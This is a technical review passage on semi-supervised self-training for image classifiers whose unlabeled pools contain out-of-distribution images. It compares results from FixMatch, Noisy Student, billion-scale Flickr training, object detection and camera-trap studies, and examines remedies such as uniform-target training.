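The harm varied between datasets. With 50 known classes from CIFAR-100, FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, while UDA, a related method, rose from 38.0% to 39.6%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, FixMatch fell only from 28.2% to 25.4% and FreeMatch from 29.6% to 29.1%.

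### Why plain pseudo-labeling lost so little

Plain pseudo-labeling and FixMatch both accept images whose confidence is above a threshold, but they learn very different amounts from an accepted image. Plain pseudo-labeling compares a prediction with a hard label made from that prediction, so an image accepted with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05. FixMatch compares the label with the prediction on a heavily distorted copy. If the model gives the assigned class only 0.5 on that copy, the loss is 0.69, about 13 times as large. The larger loss helps when the label is right but does more damage when it is wrong. He and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the loss in plain pseudo-labeling is very small.

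A method can look robust to out-of-distribution images because it makes little use of the unlabeled pool. On CIFAR-100, plain pseudo-labeling lost less than a point when these images were added, but even with a clean pool it was no better than the supervised baseline.

The FixMatch figures are less reliable than their size suggests. FixMatch was already slightly below the baseline with a clean pool, so something in the setup other than OOD images hurt its performance. It is also missing from the tables of variation between runs. FreeMatch gives better evidence of harm. It started 14 points above the baseline and ended 18 points below it, a drop far larger than the variation between its runs. This may be because low-confidence OOD images can lower its adaptive threshold.

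### The unknown class that helped

He and colleagues conclude in their abstract that unseen classes don't necessarily harm these methods and may even improve them. The most striking support is an experiment in which FixMatch rose from 61.2% to 71.0% when all 5,000 added images came from one class.

That class was trucks, the last one in CIFAR-10. The same trucks lowered FlexMatch from 77.0% to 65.8%, SoftMatch from 76.4% to 67.1%, and plain pseudo-labeling from 67.7% to 64.8%. With frogs instead of trucks, FixMatch fell to 50.4%. Only one of the five unknown classes produced a large gain, and only in a method that had not improved with a clean pool. Out-of-distribution images are not necessarily harmful, but in these tables they usually harm the methods that benefit most from a clean pool.

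Several methods reached lower accuracy with 5,000 images of trucks than with 5,000 images spread over all five unknown classes. FlexMatch reached 65.8% with trucks and about 71.7% with the mixture, and FreeMatch reached 66.8% and 72.3%. This fits the web-image experiment, in which similar OOD images tended to share the same wrong label.

### A larger test with birds

The enlarged-pool design predates the objection. In *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification*, Su, Cheng and Maji (2021) trained classifiers to tell 200 bird species apart. They used about 6,000 labeled and 27,000 unlabeled photographs of those species, then added 122,000 photographs of 800 other species, for a contamination ratio of 82%. All of the OOD images were near-OOD.

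They also compared networks trained from scratch with networks already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of labeled wildlife photographs. The self-training in this table uses one teacher and one student, with soft labels and no threshold. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Method | From scratch, known species | From scratch, others added | Pre-trained, known species | Pre-trained, others added |
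|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 20.6 | 20.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 16.7 | 12.2 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| FixMatch | 28.1 | 19.2 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Self-training with soft labels | 22.4 | 22.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Of these four methods, FixMatch gained the most from a clean pool, but it lost all of that gain when the other species were added. This is stronger evidence than its collapse on CIFAR-10, because here FixMatch clearly beat the baseline before the addition. In a test on fungi, with settings chosen on the birds, FixMatch likewise fell from 32.2% to 25.2%, against a baseline of 31.0%.

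Plain pseudo-labeling lost 4.5 points when the network was trained from scratch, so it isn't always robust. Su and colleagues found that a higher threshold reduced the harm, but only with the iNaturalist network. With the other networks, a strict threshold helped little because confidence was a poor guide.

Soft-label self-training hardly changed, even though it used every image in the pool. A soft label for an unfamiliar bird can spread its probability over several similar species, which may do less damage than a hard label for one of them. The method's gain was already small, at about two points.

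The added photographs hurt FixMatch, but they helped when Su and colleagues used them without class labels. They pre-trained a network on unlabeled images and then trained it on the labeled birds. Including the other species in pre-training raised accuracy from 28.2% to 38.9%. Pre-training didn't assign the added images to any of the 200 species, which suggests that FixMatch's pseudo-labels, or the way it trains on them, caused the harm.

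### Accuracy and what it may hide

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, argue that test accuracy can look stable after training has gone wrong. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 40 labels and kept 50,000 ID images in the pool. They added images from two near-OOD sources, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another set of object photographs), and four far-OOD sources, SVHN house numbers, MNIST digits, random noise and pictures of textures. They tested FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and DS3L, a method designed for pools that contain OOD images, with five runs per setting.

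Two of their measures bear on self-training. The class concentration index shows whether predictions pile up in a few classes. It takes the average probability $\bar p_c$ of each class over a batch of unlabeled images and computes

$$\text{CCI}=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c\log(K\bar p_c)$$

The index is zero if all classes get equal shares. With ten classes, it reaches 2.3 if everything goes to one class.

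The OOD filtration failure ratio is the OOD acceptance rate divided by the ID acceptance rate, $b/a$ in the notation of the base-rate formula. It is zero for a perfect filter and one for a filter that accepts both groups at the same rate.

The table shows results for equal numbers of ID and OOD images, with the standard deviation between runs. It leaves out textures because there were only enough texture images for a contamination ratio of 10%.

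| OOD source | FixMatch accuracy (%) | FlexMatch accuracy (%) | FixMatch concentration | FixMatch failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 ± 4.3 | 79.2 ± 2.7 | 0.14 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5 ± 2.1 | 64.3 ± 1.8 | 0.23 | 0.022 |
| STL-10 | 63.4 ± 5.9 | 68.4 ± 4.1 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| SVHN | 70.5 ± 5.6 | 69.4 ± 4.4 | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MNIST | 67.8 ± 2.5 | 70.5 ± 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| Random noise | 69.0 ± 3.5 | 71.0 ± 5.8 | 0.48 | 0.011 |

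The main example in *C-Score* is FixMatch with images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while the concentration index nearly quadrupled. The paper treats this as degradation that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

However, the index includes the OOD images, so it can rise even if the model's predictions for cats and dogs don't change. Suppose half of a batch is ID and spread evenly over the ten classes, and the other half is house numbers that all get one label. That class then has an average probability of 0.55, each of the others has 0.05, and the index is 0.63. If the house numbers were split evenly between two classes, the index would be 0.38. The measured index of 0.55 lies between these values. It shows that the model put unfamiliar images into a few classes, which matters if a later round trains on them, but it doesn't show that the model got worse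 on the known classes.

The comparison between accuracy and concentration also uses measurements from different points in training. The accuracy is the best test result at any point in a run, while the concentration is an average over the last ten epochs (256 training steps each). If a run peaked early and then got worse, its best accuracy would not show the decline, but its final accuracy would.

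The runs also vary enough to make the house-number result uncertain. It is compatible with a true loss of five points or a gain of a few. The nine-point loss with CIFAR-100 is well outside what chance would produce.

### Did the wrong labels cause the loss?

At a contamination ratio of 50%, a failure ratio of 0.022 means only about 2% of the accepted images were OOD. FixMatch still lost nine points with CIFAR-100 images. If the ratio is right, wrong labels on OOD images were rare by the end of training and may not explain the whole loss. The paper reports the ratio only for the last ten epochs, so these wrong labels could have been more common earlier.

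The makeup of the batches is another cause. Chen and colleagues keep the number of ID images in the pool constant, but every training step uses 448 unlabeled images regardless of pool size. At a ratio of 50%, only about 224 of them are ID, so each ID image appears about 230 times over a whole run instead of 460. FixMatch also divides its loss by the size of the whole batch, so the ID images count for half as much in each step. Adding OOD images therefore still reduces training on ID images, which is the same confound as with a fixed pool.

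Random noise makes a rough control for this, because it dilutes the batches just as much but has no objects in it. The extra loss from replacing noise with CIFAR-100 images was similar in all three ordinary methods:

| Method | Loss with noise | Loss with CIFAR-100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 2.3 points | 8.8 points | 6.5 points |
| FlexMatch | 8.2 points | 14.9 points | 6.7 points |
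| SoftMatch | 5.5 points | 12.7 points | 7.2 points |

The comparison suggests that dilution can't explain the whole drop, and that the content of the CIFAR-100 images accounts for roughly seven points of it. Noise isn't perfectly neutral, though, since it can affect a network in other ways.

The failure ratio may be unreliable. For SoftMatch it was 0.031 or 0.032 with every source, from photographs of objects to random noise, although some of these should be much easier to filter out than others. The entropy figures for FixMatch are also hard to reconcile with the ratio. When noise made up 30% of the pool, the average entropy over all unlabeled images was 0.139, so the noise images averaged at most 0.46, even if the ID images contributed nothing. That corresponds to a confidence of roughly 0.83 to 0.92, yet more than 95% of the noise images supposedly fell below the threshold. With FixMatch's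 usual threshold of 0.95, most of their confidences would have to lie just below it, which is possible but would be a strange coincidence.

A higher ratio also did not mean more harm. With 10% contamination, the ratio was 0.014 for CIFAR-100 images and between 0.037 and 0.045 for the four far-OOD sources. The far-OOD images passed more often, yet average accuracy rose with all four sources, to between 74.6% and 75.9%. Some of that rise could be chance, because all four comparisons use the same five clean runs, which vary widely. FlexMatch, which had a much better clean result, showed no such gain with house-number images.

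STL-10 is a poor example of an OOD source for this task. Nine of its ten labeled classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, with monkeys in place of frogs. Its large unlabeled set, which must have supplied most of the 50,000 images here, also includes other animals and vehicles. Some images counted as OOD therefore belong to a CIFAR-10 class. FixMatch still lost almost as much accuracy with STL-10 as with CIFAR-100. Dilution and visual differences between the two datasets may be part of the reason.

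### Near-OOD or far-OOD

The studies disagree about which kind of OOD image does more harm. He and colleagues conclude that images closer to the known classes do less damage, but *C-Score* reports the largest losses with near-OOD images. Both studies used MNIST digits as a far-OOD source, so their results can be compared fairly directly. For the first study, the near-OOD column below averages five experiments, each with 5,000 images from one unknown CIFAR-10 class, and the last column does the same for five digits. The second study used CIFAR-100 images and digits at a ratio of 50%.

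| Study | Method | No OOD images | Near-OOD | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | FixMatch | 61.2% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| He and colleagues | FlexMatch | 77.0% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| He and colleagues | SoftMatch | 76.4% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | FixMatch | 71.3% | 62.5% | 67.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | FlexMatch | 79.2% | 64.3% | 70.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | SoftMatch | 72.7% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

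In both studies, near-OOD images were the more harmful kind for FixMatch, but the results for FlexMatch and SoftMatch differed between the studies. In the first study, 5,000 digit images harmed FlexMatch more than 25,000 near-OOD images did.

He and colleagues state in an appendix that more distant images have a smaller effect, which seems to contradict their main text. They base this on how little the results changed when the digits came from more classes. With one to five digit classes, FlexMatch stayed between 61.1% and 62.1%. But all five results were about 15 points below the clean one, so the digits had a large effect.

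Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, describe a way for far-OOD images to do harm without getting confident labels. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each feature $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the current batch:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 among ID images and 4 among OOD images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If half the batch is OOD, the overall mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. An average ID image then gets a normalized value of −0.9 instead of 0, and differences between ID images shrink by more than half. The network keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training, so the distortion can persist.

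In a small artificial problem with two classes of points, Zhao and colleagues found that OOD points near the boundary between the classes distorted that boundary with or without batch normalization. Distant points had little effect unless the network used batch normalization. Keeping batch normalization's stored averages fixed reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The accuracy of a digit classifier with batch normalization also fell quickly as they added pictures of clothing to its unlabeled pool.

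Batch normalization may explain some of the far-OOD harm, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the networks in both studies normally include it. Nor is it the only way for far-OOD images to do harm. The earlier *USE* experiments by the same group used vision transformers, which normally don't have batch normalization. With 200 labels for CIFAR-100, the supervised baseline was 64.7%. These are the averages over contamination ratios from zero to 80%, without the filter that the paper proposes:

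| Method | Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) | SVHN (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 65.7% | 67.8% |
| FlexMatch | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| UDA | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| MixMatch | 62.6% | 54.3% |

As in the other two studies, FixMatch did worse with near-OOD images. MixMatch did far worse with images of house numbers, ending ten points below the baseline. It has no confidence threshold to exclude these images, so each one affects training through its guessed label.

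This suggests that near-OOD images usually do more harm than distant ones when a fixed threshold does most of the filtering, because more near-OOD images look like a known class. Without a fixed threshold, or when the threshold depends on the whole pool, distant images can do at least as much harm. Ordinary self-training with a fixed threshold is closest to the FixMatch case, but it doesn't train on distorted copies in the same way, so the losses may not be the same size.

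### What one run can't show about rounds

FixMatch and similar methods relabel images at every step instead of in rounds, so a drop in accuracy at the end of a run doesn't show whether a second teacher would accept more out-of-distribution images than the first.

The measurements over time in *C-Score* don't show steadily rising confidence either. For FixMatch with many images of house numbers in the pool, average entropy fell early in training and rose later, meaning predictions became less certain again. This average combines ID and OOD images, and the paper doesn't report their acceptance rates separately over time, so we can't tell whether the number of accepted OOD images rose, fell or stayed the same.

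Accuracy on known classes is also the wrong measure for predicting how well a model will select images in the next round. In the web-image experiment, a classifier could still be more accurate than its first teacher after its OOD-detection AUROC had dropped sharply. Such a model would appear unharmed in a single-run experiment, although it would make a worse teacher.

In the bird experiments, Su and colleagues ran one method, curriculum labeling, for five rounds with a known share of OOD images in the pool. It accepted the most confident 20% of the pool in the first round, then 40%, and so on up to 100%, so by the end it had given a hard label to all 122,000 photographs of other species. Trained from scratch, it reached 20.2% accuracy with those photographs in the pool and 20.5% without them. Starting from the iNaturalist network, it reached 69.1% in both cases, compared with 65.4% for the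 supervised baseline.

Five rounds of self-training that ended by accepting every OOD image did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the pre-trained network kept its full gain of almost four points. The iNaturalist network had already trained on more than a thousand bird species, including some in the test, so its features probably separated known from unknown species. Su and colleagues report only final accuracy, not per-round results or any measure of OOD detection. Their pool had about five OOD images per ID image, compared with a hundred in the web-image pool.

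## Experience with very large and real-world image pools

Noisy Student is the strongest counterexample to the decline that Augustin and Hein measured on CIFAR. Xie and colleagues developed it in 2019 and 2020, using about 300 million images from Google's JFT collection as the unlabeled pool and ignoring their existing labels. They reported that a large fraction of the images belonged to no ImageNet class, and they set a confidence threshold of only 0.3. Accuracy on ImageNet still rose in each of three rounds and ended at 88.4%, two points above the best earlier result.

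### Three rounds on 300 million images

Xie and colleagues selected the images with EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in a family that runs up to B7 and the much larger L2. The quota of 130,000 images per class gave them 130 million training examples drawn from 81 million different images, about 27% of the pool. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ordinary self-training always used less than 1% of its pool.

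| Stage | Network | Unlabeled images per labeled image in a batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | B7 | none | 85.0% |
| Round 1 | L2 | 14 | 87.6% |
| Round 2 | L2 | 14 | 88.1% |
| Round 3 | L2 | 28 | 88.4% |

Only the second round changed the teacher and kept the other settings the same, so its half-point gain isolates the effect of a better teacher. The first round also switched to a larger network, L2, but size explains little of that round's gain, since L2 reaches only 85.5% when it trains on ImageNet alone.

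The third round doubled the number of unlabeled images per labeled one, and a side experiment suggests that this can matter more than repeating the training. An L2 teacher with 87.4% accuracy produced a student with the same accuracy when the ratio was three to one, and a student with 87.9% when it was six to one. A B7 network also stopped improving after several rounds, at 86.9%. Accuracy therefore sometimes leveled off over repeated rounds, but it didn't fall the way PyramidNet's did on CIFAR.

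L2's accuracy also rose on distorted images, from 66.6% to 77.8% on ImageNet-C, a set of test images with noise, blur and similar defects. By contrast, PyramidNet's error on distorted CIFAR-10 images had risen by almost nine points.

Xie and colleagues don't report how well the final model's confidence separates ID from OOD images, so its higher accuracy doesn't rule out the kind of hidden damage that ResNet50 showed on CIFAR-10.

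### Explanations for the improvement

Xie and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them, using a single round of self-training each time. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Change | Network | Supervised baseline | Full method | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise on unlabeled images | B5 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| No class balancing | B0 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
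| No class balancing | B3 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Pseudo-labels first, human labels afterwards | B0 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Pseudo-labels only | B0 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 72.6 |

The noise consists of randomly distorting the images and randomly skipping some of the network's units and layers at each step. The teacher labels clean images without this noise, so the student has a harder task. Noise accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained in this test. But accuracy stayed slightly above the baseline even without it, so noise explains why the student learned more but not why the OOD images did so little harm.

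Class balancing explains even less. When Xie and colleagues dropped it and used every image with a confidence above 0.3, without ranking the images or limiting the number per class, the students still beat the baseline. The CIFAR experiments also balanced their classes and used soft labels.

A strong teacher helps, but high accuracy on the known classes was not necessary for improvement or enough to prevent decline. With the final L2 model as teacher and milder distortions, students from B0 to B7 scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than students with a teacher of their own size. But B0 improved from 77.3% to 78.1% even with a B0 teacher. The first PyramidNet teacher on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% accurate, yet its students got worse.

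The larger student also explains less of the improvement than it first appears to. With a B0 teacher, a B1 student reached 79.5% and a B0 student 77.9%, but B1 reaches 79.2% with labeled images alone, so most of that difference comes from the network itself. All eight sizes from B0 to B7 improved by 0.8 to 1.4 points with a teacher of the same size.

The human labels matter, since a student trained only on pseudo-labels was almost five points worse than the baseline (last row of the table). Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool differs greatly from ImageNet. Yet human labels made up only one in 15 training examples in the first round and one in 29 in the third, compared with one in six and one in 16 on CIFAR.

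Xie and colleagues did not vary the number of classes in any experiment. A random photograph is much more likely to belong to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes than to one of CIFAR-10's ten, and by the base-rate formula, a higher ID share in the pool improves the selection even with the same filter. Wrong labels might also do less damage with more classes, because an unfamiliar animal can get the label of a close relative. This explanation is plausible, but ordinary self-training still lowered AUROC by about eight points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

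Another untested difference, which may be more important, is how often the images were selected. Xie and colleagues describe one selection, made by B0 before training began. Later teachers relabeled the images, but the paper mentions no new selection. If the set stayed fixed, a teacher that had become too confident about OOD images couldn't add more of them. On CIFAR, each new teacher selected from the whole pool again, with a larger quota. A direct test would let L2 select the images for its next round and compare the result with training on the fixed set.

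The improvement doesn't depend on Google's private JFT collection. Xie and colleagues repeated a single round with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs. Most classes had fewer than 130,000 suitable images, and only 34 million images remained after selection. B7 reached 86.2%, compared with 86.4% with JFT and 85.0% for the baseline.

### Hard and soft labels on unfamiliar images

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues compared hard and soft labels at different levels of teacher confidence. They divided the pool into ten confidence bands, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and took 1.3 million images from each. For each band, they trained one B0 student with hard labels and one with soft labels, using those images together with the 1.3 million labeled images.

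Hard and soft labels both clearly improved accuracy in the high-confidence bands. In the low-confidence bands, hard labels could push accuracy below the baseline, but soft labels did not. This makes sense because a hard label discards the teacher's uncertainty. With a larger teacher, though, hard labels did as well as soft labels or slightly better.

The experiment treats low-confidence images as out-of-domain, so it can't show what happens with out-of-domain images that get high confidence. A teapot image with a confidence of 0.954 for "cat" would fall into the top band and count as in-domain, and its soft label would be almost the same as a hard one. Still, the top band as a whole improved the student, so the benefit from its other images outweighed the harm from any confident mistakes.

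### A billion images chosen by hashtag

*Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues, 2019) succeeded at this scale before Noisy Student. It used a teacher to rank about 90 million Flickr photographs for each ImageNet class, trained a student on only the top 16,000 per class, and then fine-tuned the student on the human-labeled images. Fine-tuning means further training, usually with small adjustments.

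When teacher and student had the same design, ResNet-50 gained 1.2 points and a larger network gained 1.8. A second round added another 0.3 and 0.7 points. Yalniz and colleagues warn that self-training can amplify errors, and credit the fine-tuning with correcting them. Their results support this, since a ResNet-50 student with a much stronger teacher was 75.9% accurate before fine-tuning, below the supervised baseline of 76.4%, and 79.1% accurate afterwards.

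As with the teapot, though, the human labels don't directly correct the student when it labels unrelated images as cats, and ImageNet's own test images wouldn't reveal the problem.

Yalniz and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy was stable between 4,000 and 32,000 images per class and fell when they took more. They attribute the drop to wrong labels. The useful limit depends on the size of the pool as well as the network, because a larger pool has more good examples of each class.

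The billion images in the title weren't a random sample of the web. Each had at least one of 1,500 hashtags that matched an ImageNet class, so the people who posted the photographs had already done some of the filtering. Yalniz and colleagues compared ways of choosing eight million training images from this pool for a ResNet-50 student:

| Selection | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked images, equal numbers per class | 79.2% |
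| Highest-ranked images, unequal numbers per class | 78.4% |
| Random images with a matching hashtag, equal numbers per class | 76.8% |
| Supervised baseline | 76.4% |

The teacher's ranking gave 2.4 points more than hashtags alone, so confidence can be a very useful guide when many images in the pool are already relevant. The best ResNet-50 result, 81.2%, needed even more human input because its teacher was first trained with the hashtags as labels. That result shouldn't count as evidence for self-training on an unfiltered pool.

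### Unknown objects in object detection

In object detection, one photograph can contain both known and unknown objects, so discarding unrelated photographs isn't enough to keep unknown objects out of training.

Liu and colleagues tested this with COCO, a dataset with 80 object categories. They treated 40 categories as known and gave the detector 4,000 labeled images without any unknown objects. They used Unbiased Teacher, which keeps confident detections as pseudo-labels and continuously updates the teacher with a running average of the student's weights. They measured mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

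| Unlabeled images | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | 32,091 | 22.1 |
| Also images with known and unknown objects | 94,144 | 20.0 |
| Also images with unknown objects only | 113,266 | 19.9 |

The detector still did better than one trained without unlabeled images, which scored about 16. But it lost roughly a third of its gain, and nearly all of that loss appeared when the mixed images were added. Each of these contains at least one known object, so they should have been useful. This makes dilution a less likely explanation than it was for FixMatch, although scores vary by almost a point between runs in a similar setting.

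Liu and colleagues also found that the detector mistook unknown objects for known ones more often as training went on, even without a growing quota. They call this semantic expansion and attribute it to training on the wrong labels, which leads the updated teacher to produce more of them. A general rise in confidence during training could also contribute. Pseudo-labels made the detector's confidence worse at separating known from unknown objects, which matches the falling AUROC on CIFAR.

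Unlike Xie and colleagues, they varied the number of known classes. Self-training raised the score by 1.5 points with 20 known classes, 4.3 with 40, and 6.5 with 60. This fits the idea that ImageNet's many classes protected Noisy Student. However, making more classes known both removes unknown objects and adds useful ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

At a larger scale, the harm from unknown objects no longer cancelled the benefit of self-training. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on all 80 COCO categories with about 117,000 labeled images, and used 1.7 million images from OpenImages as the pool. OpenImages has 601 categories, most of them absent from COCO. Self-training raised the detector's score from 40.9 to 41.8, almost half the gain from using human labels for the COCO categories in OpenImages, which raised it to 42.9.

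### Birds, fungi and camera traps

Pools of closely related species arise naturally, because many more people can recognize a bird than can name its species. Su and colleagues took their bird photographs from a 2020 competition, and they report that its participants also had trouble benefiting at all from the other species. They built a similar test for fungi, with 4,141 labeled and 13,166 unlabeled photographs of 200 known species, plus 64,871 photographs of 1,194 other species. In both datasets, some known species have many more photographs than others, as in real collections.

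Pre-training mattered more than the choice of self-training method. A network pre-trained on ImageNet or iNaturalist and then trained only on the labeled photographs beat every semi-supervised method trained from scratch. With pre-trained networks, no method reliably benefited from images of the extra species. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Taxonomic Labels* (2021) also found that images of new classes lowered accuracy. Broader labels, such as an animal's family, helped, but selecting the relevant images remained difficult.

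Camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, are closer to everyday use. One camera can take 10,000 pictures a month. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers for 182 classes on about 130,000 labeled images from 243 cameras. Their pool had 819,120 images from 3,215 other cameras, and they tested on 48 more. At least 108,452 of the pool images (13%) showed species that were not in the labeled data.

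They ran the same methods on microscope images of tissue from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. The scores, all in percent, are F1 averaged over species for the camera-trap images, accuracy for the tumor images, and accuracy in the lowest-scoring region of the world for the satellite images.

| Method | Camera traps | Tumors | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
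| Plain pseudo-labeling | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| True labels for the pool | 44.0 | – | 58.7 |

On camera-trap images, no method beat the supervised baseline. Training on the pool with true labels, excluding the unknown species, raised the score by almost 12 points, so the pool contained useful information. Noisy Student, which was run without a confidence threshold, trained on every image of an unknown species and still matched the baseline.

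The other columns suggest that the unknown species may not explain the missing gain. Every tissue image either contains tumor or doesn't, so that pool has no unknown classes, yet plain pseudo-labeling scored 14 points below the baseline there, though the results varied widely between runs. New cameras and hospitals change the lighting, background or color of an image, and this alone can produce wrong labels. None of the images in the camera-trap pool came from the cameras in the test, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect this difference as a cause of the missing gain. Nobody has repeated the experiment with only the unknown species removed, so it isn't known how much they contributed.

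A more recent field study shows that a better threshold may achieve little with camera traps. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapted an existing wildlife model to British species, without self-training. The researchers chose new confidence thresholds on 4,626 validation images and applied them to a separate set of unfamiliar images, where accuracy changed from 88.8% to 88.9%. The model misclassified fewer empty pictures as animals but missed more real animals, so both acceptance rates in the base-rate formula fell.

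A single threshold doesn't suit every pool either. *From Articles to Canopies* (2026) used pseudo-labels to identify tree species and needed a separate cutoff for each dataset, keeping pseudo-labels that scored at least 0.99 in one and 0.85 in another. The score also takes neighboring trees into account, so it isn't ordinary softmax confidence.

### Accurate labels without a gain

Self-training can also fail to help when nearly all of the pseudo-labels are right. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* tested it on 10,000 training photographs of seven types of sky, with a confidence threshold of 0.95 and between 100 and 3,999 labeled images. The pool had no OOD images. When the researchers checked the accepted pseudo-labels against hidden human labels, 94.6% to 97.7% were correct.

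They also ran an unusually careful control. After the first round, they continued training one copy of the model with labeled images and pseudo-labels, and another for the same number of steps with the labeled images alone. The copy trained with pseudo-labels ended between 0.65 points worse and 0.12 points better than the other. Without this control, some of the benefit of extra training could have been mistaken for a benefit of self-training.

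The sky types that passed the threshold most often were mostly not the ones the model needed to learn about. The last column gives the supervised model's F1 score.

| Type of sky | Accepted with 100 labels | Accepted with 3,999 labels | F1 with 3,999 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 72% | 94% | 0.97 |
| Rain and storm clouds | 32% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Low layered clouds | 18% | 33% | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 4% | 23% | 0.38 |

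The pattern has exceptions. With 3,999 labels, 89% of altocumulus images passed, although the model's F1 for that type was only 0.63. But the overall tendency follows from the selection rule. The average confidence of accepted images was at least 98%, so a correct label typically gave a loss below about 0.02 and changed the model little. The study used no image distortions like those that made confident images harder for the student in Noisy Student. It also kept most of the network frozen and ran only one round, so other versions of self-training might have gained more from the same labels.

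This result makes the camera-trap evidence harder to interpret, because a lack of improvement doesn't necessarily mean that wrong labels did harm. It also shows that stricter thresholds have a drawback. They may exclude more OOD images, but the ID images they keep tend to be ones the classifier already recognizes.

### Deliberately planted images

The unrelated images in the experiments above entered the pool by accident. People can also plant images on the web, hoping that a developer will collect them and a classifier will confidently mislabel them. Results for accidental contamination may underestimate that risk, because someone who plants images can choose them for the harm they do.

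## What the remedies reveal about the cause

Remedies can serve as a test of whether misplaced confidence in OOD images causes the decay over rounds. If it does, training that lowers this confidence should stop the decay, while a stricter cutoff on the same confidence should not. The results mostly fit this prediction, but several remedies improve accuracy for reasons that have little to do with OOD images, and some filters fail badly when labels are scarce.

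### The OOD-aware scheme

Augustin and Hein train their first teacher on the labeled images and the whole pool at once. Labeled images keep their human labels. Every image in the pool $U$ gets the uniform target, which is $1/K$ for each class:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat p(x_i)\big)+\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{z\in U}L\big(\tfrac1K\mathbf 1,\hat p(z)\big)$$

Each round then goes as follows:

1. Rescale the teacher's scores with a temperature chosen on held-out ID images, because the uniform targets tend to make it underconfident on them.
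2. Let the teacher label the whole pool.
3. In each class, select the most confident images that pass both the precision threshold and the OOD threshold, up to the quota.
4. Give the selected images the teacher's soft labels, and give all other pool images a damped label.
5. Train the student. Labeled and selected images share one average in the loss, and the unselected images form another with the same weight.

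A damped label lies halfway between the teacher's prediction and the uniform distribution:

$$v(z)=\frac12\left(\frac1K+\hat p_t(z)\right)$$

This damping gradually corrects mistakes on OOD images, and ordinary self-training has nothing like it. Suppose a teacher with three classes gives a teapot 0.9 for "cat", just short of the threshold. The damped target is 0.617. If the student learns each target exactly, the next two are 0.475 and 0.404. The excess over one third halves every round, whereas plain soft labels would keep the prediction at 0.9. But a teapot that scores above both thresholds gets an undamped label, so the scheme relies on the first teacher scoring few OOD images that high.

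### The first lemma

It seems odd to train the teacher towards uncertainty on a pool that contains the very images it should find. Augustin and Hein's first lemma explains why this can work. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the best prediction for the first teacher is

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{p_{in}(k\mid x)\,p_{in}(x)+\frac1K\,p_{all}(x)}{p_{in}(x)+p_{all}(x)}=(1-w)\,p_{in}(k\mid x)+\frac{w}{K}$$

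where $w$ is the same weight as in the recursion, the pool's share of the combined density at $x$. The table takes ten classes and an image whose true probabilities are 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. For the teapot, these true probabilities don't matter.

| Image | $w$ | Dog | Cat | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image, pool 1% ID | 0.01 | 0.793 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| ID image, pool all ID | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
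| Looks like a wolf, common in the pool | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Teapot | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The uniform targets change how images rank by confidence, but they don't change the predicted class, because "dog" remains the most probable class whenever $w$ is below 1. An ordinary softmax only estimates how probable each class is if the image is known. This teacher's confidence also falls when similar images are much more common in the pool than among the labeled images, which roughly accounts for the missing factor, the probability that the image is known.

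The lemma also suggests that the method is best suited to badly contaminated pools. When only 1% of the pool is in-distribution, confidence on a clear dog image barely falls. In a clean pool it would fall by nearly half, and the calibration step would have much more to correct.

### Which parts of the scheme matter

Adding only the OOD threshold to ordinary self-training did not stop OOD-detection AUROC from falling, while the full scheme kept it nearly steady. Both versions compute their thresholds the same way, so the difference must come from training on low-confidence targets. This supports the view that the problem was how the teacher ranked images, not just where the threshold was set.

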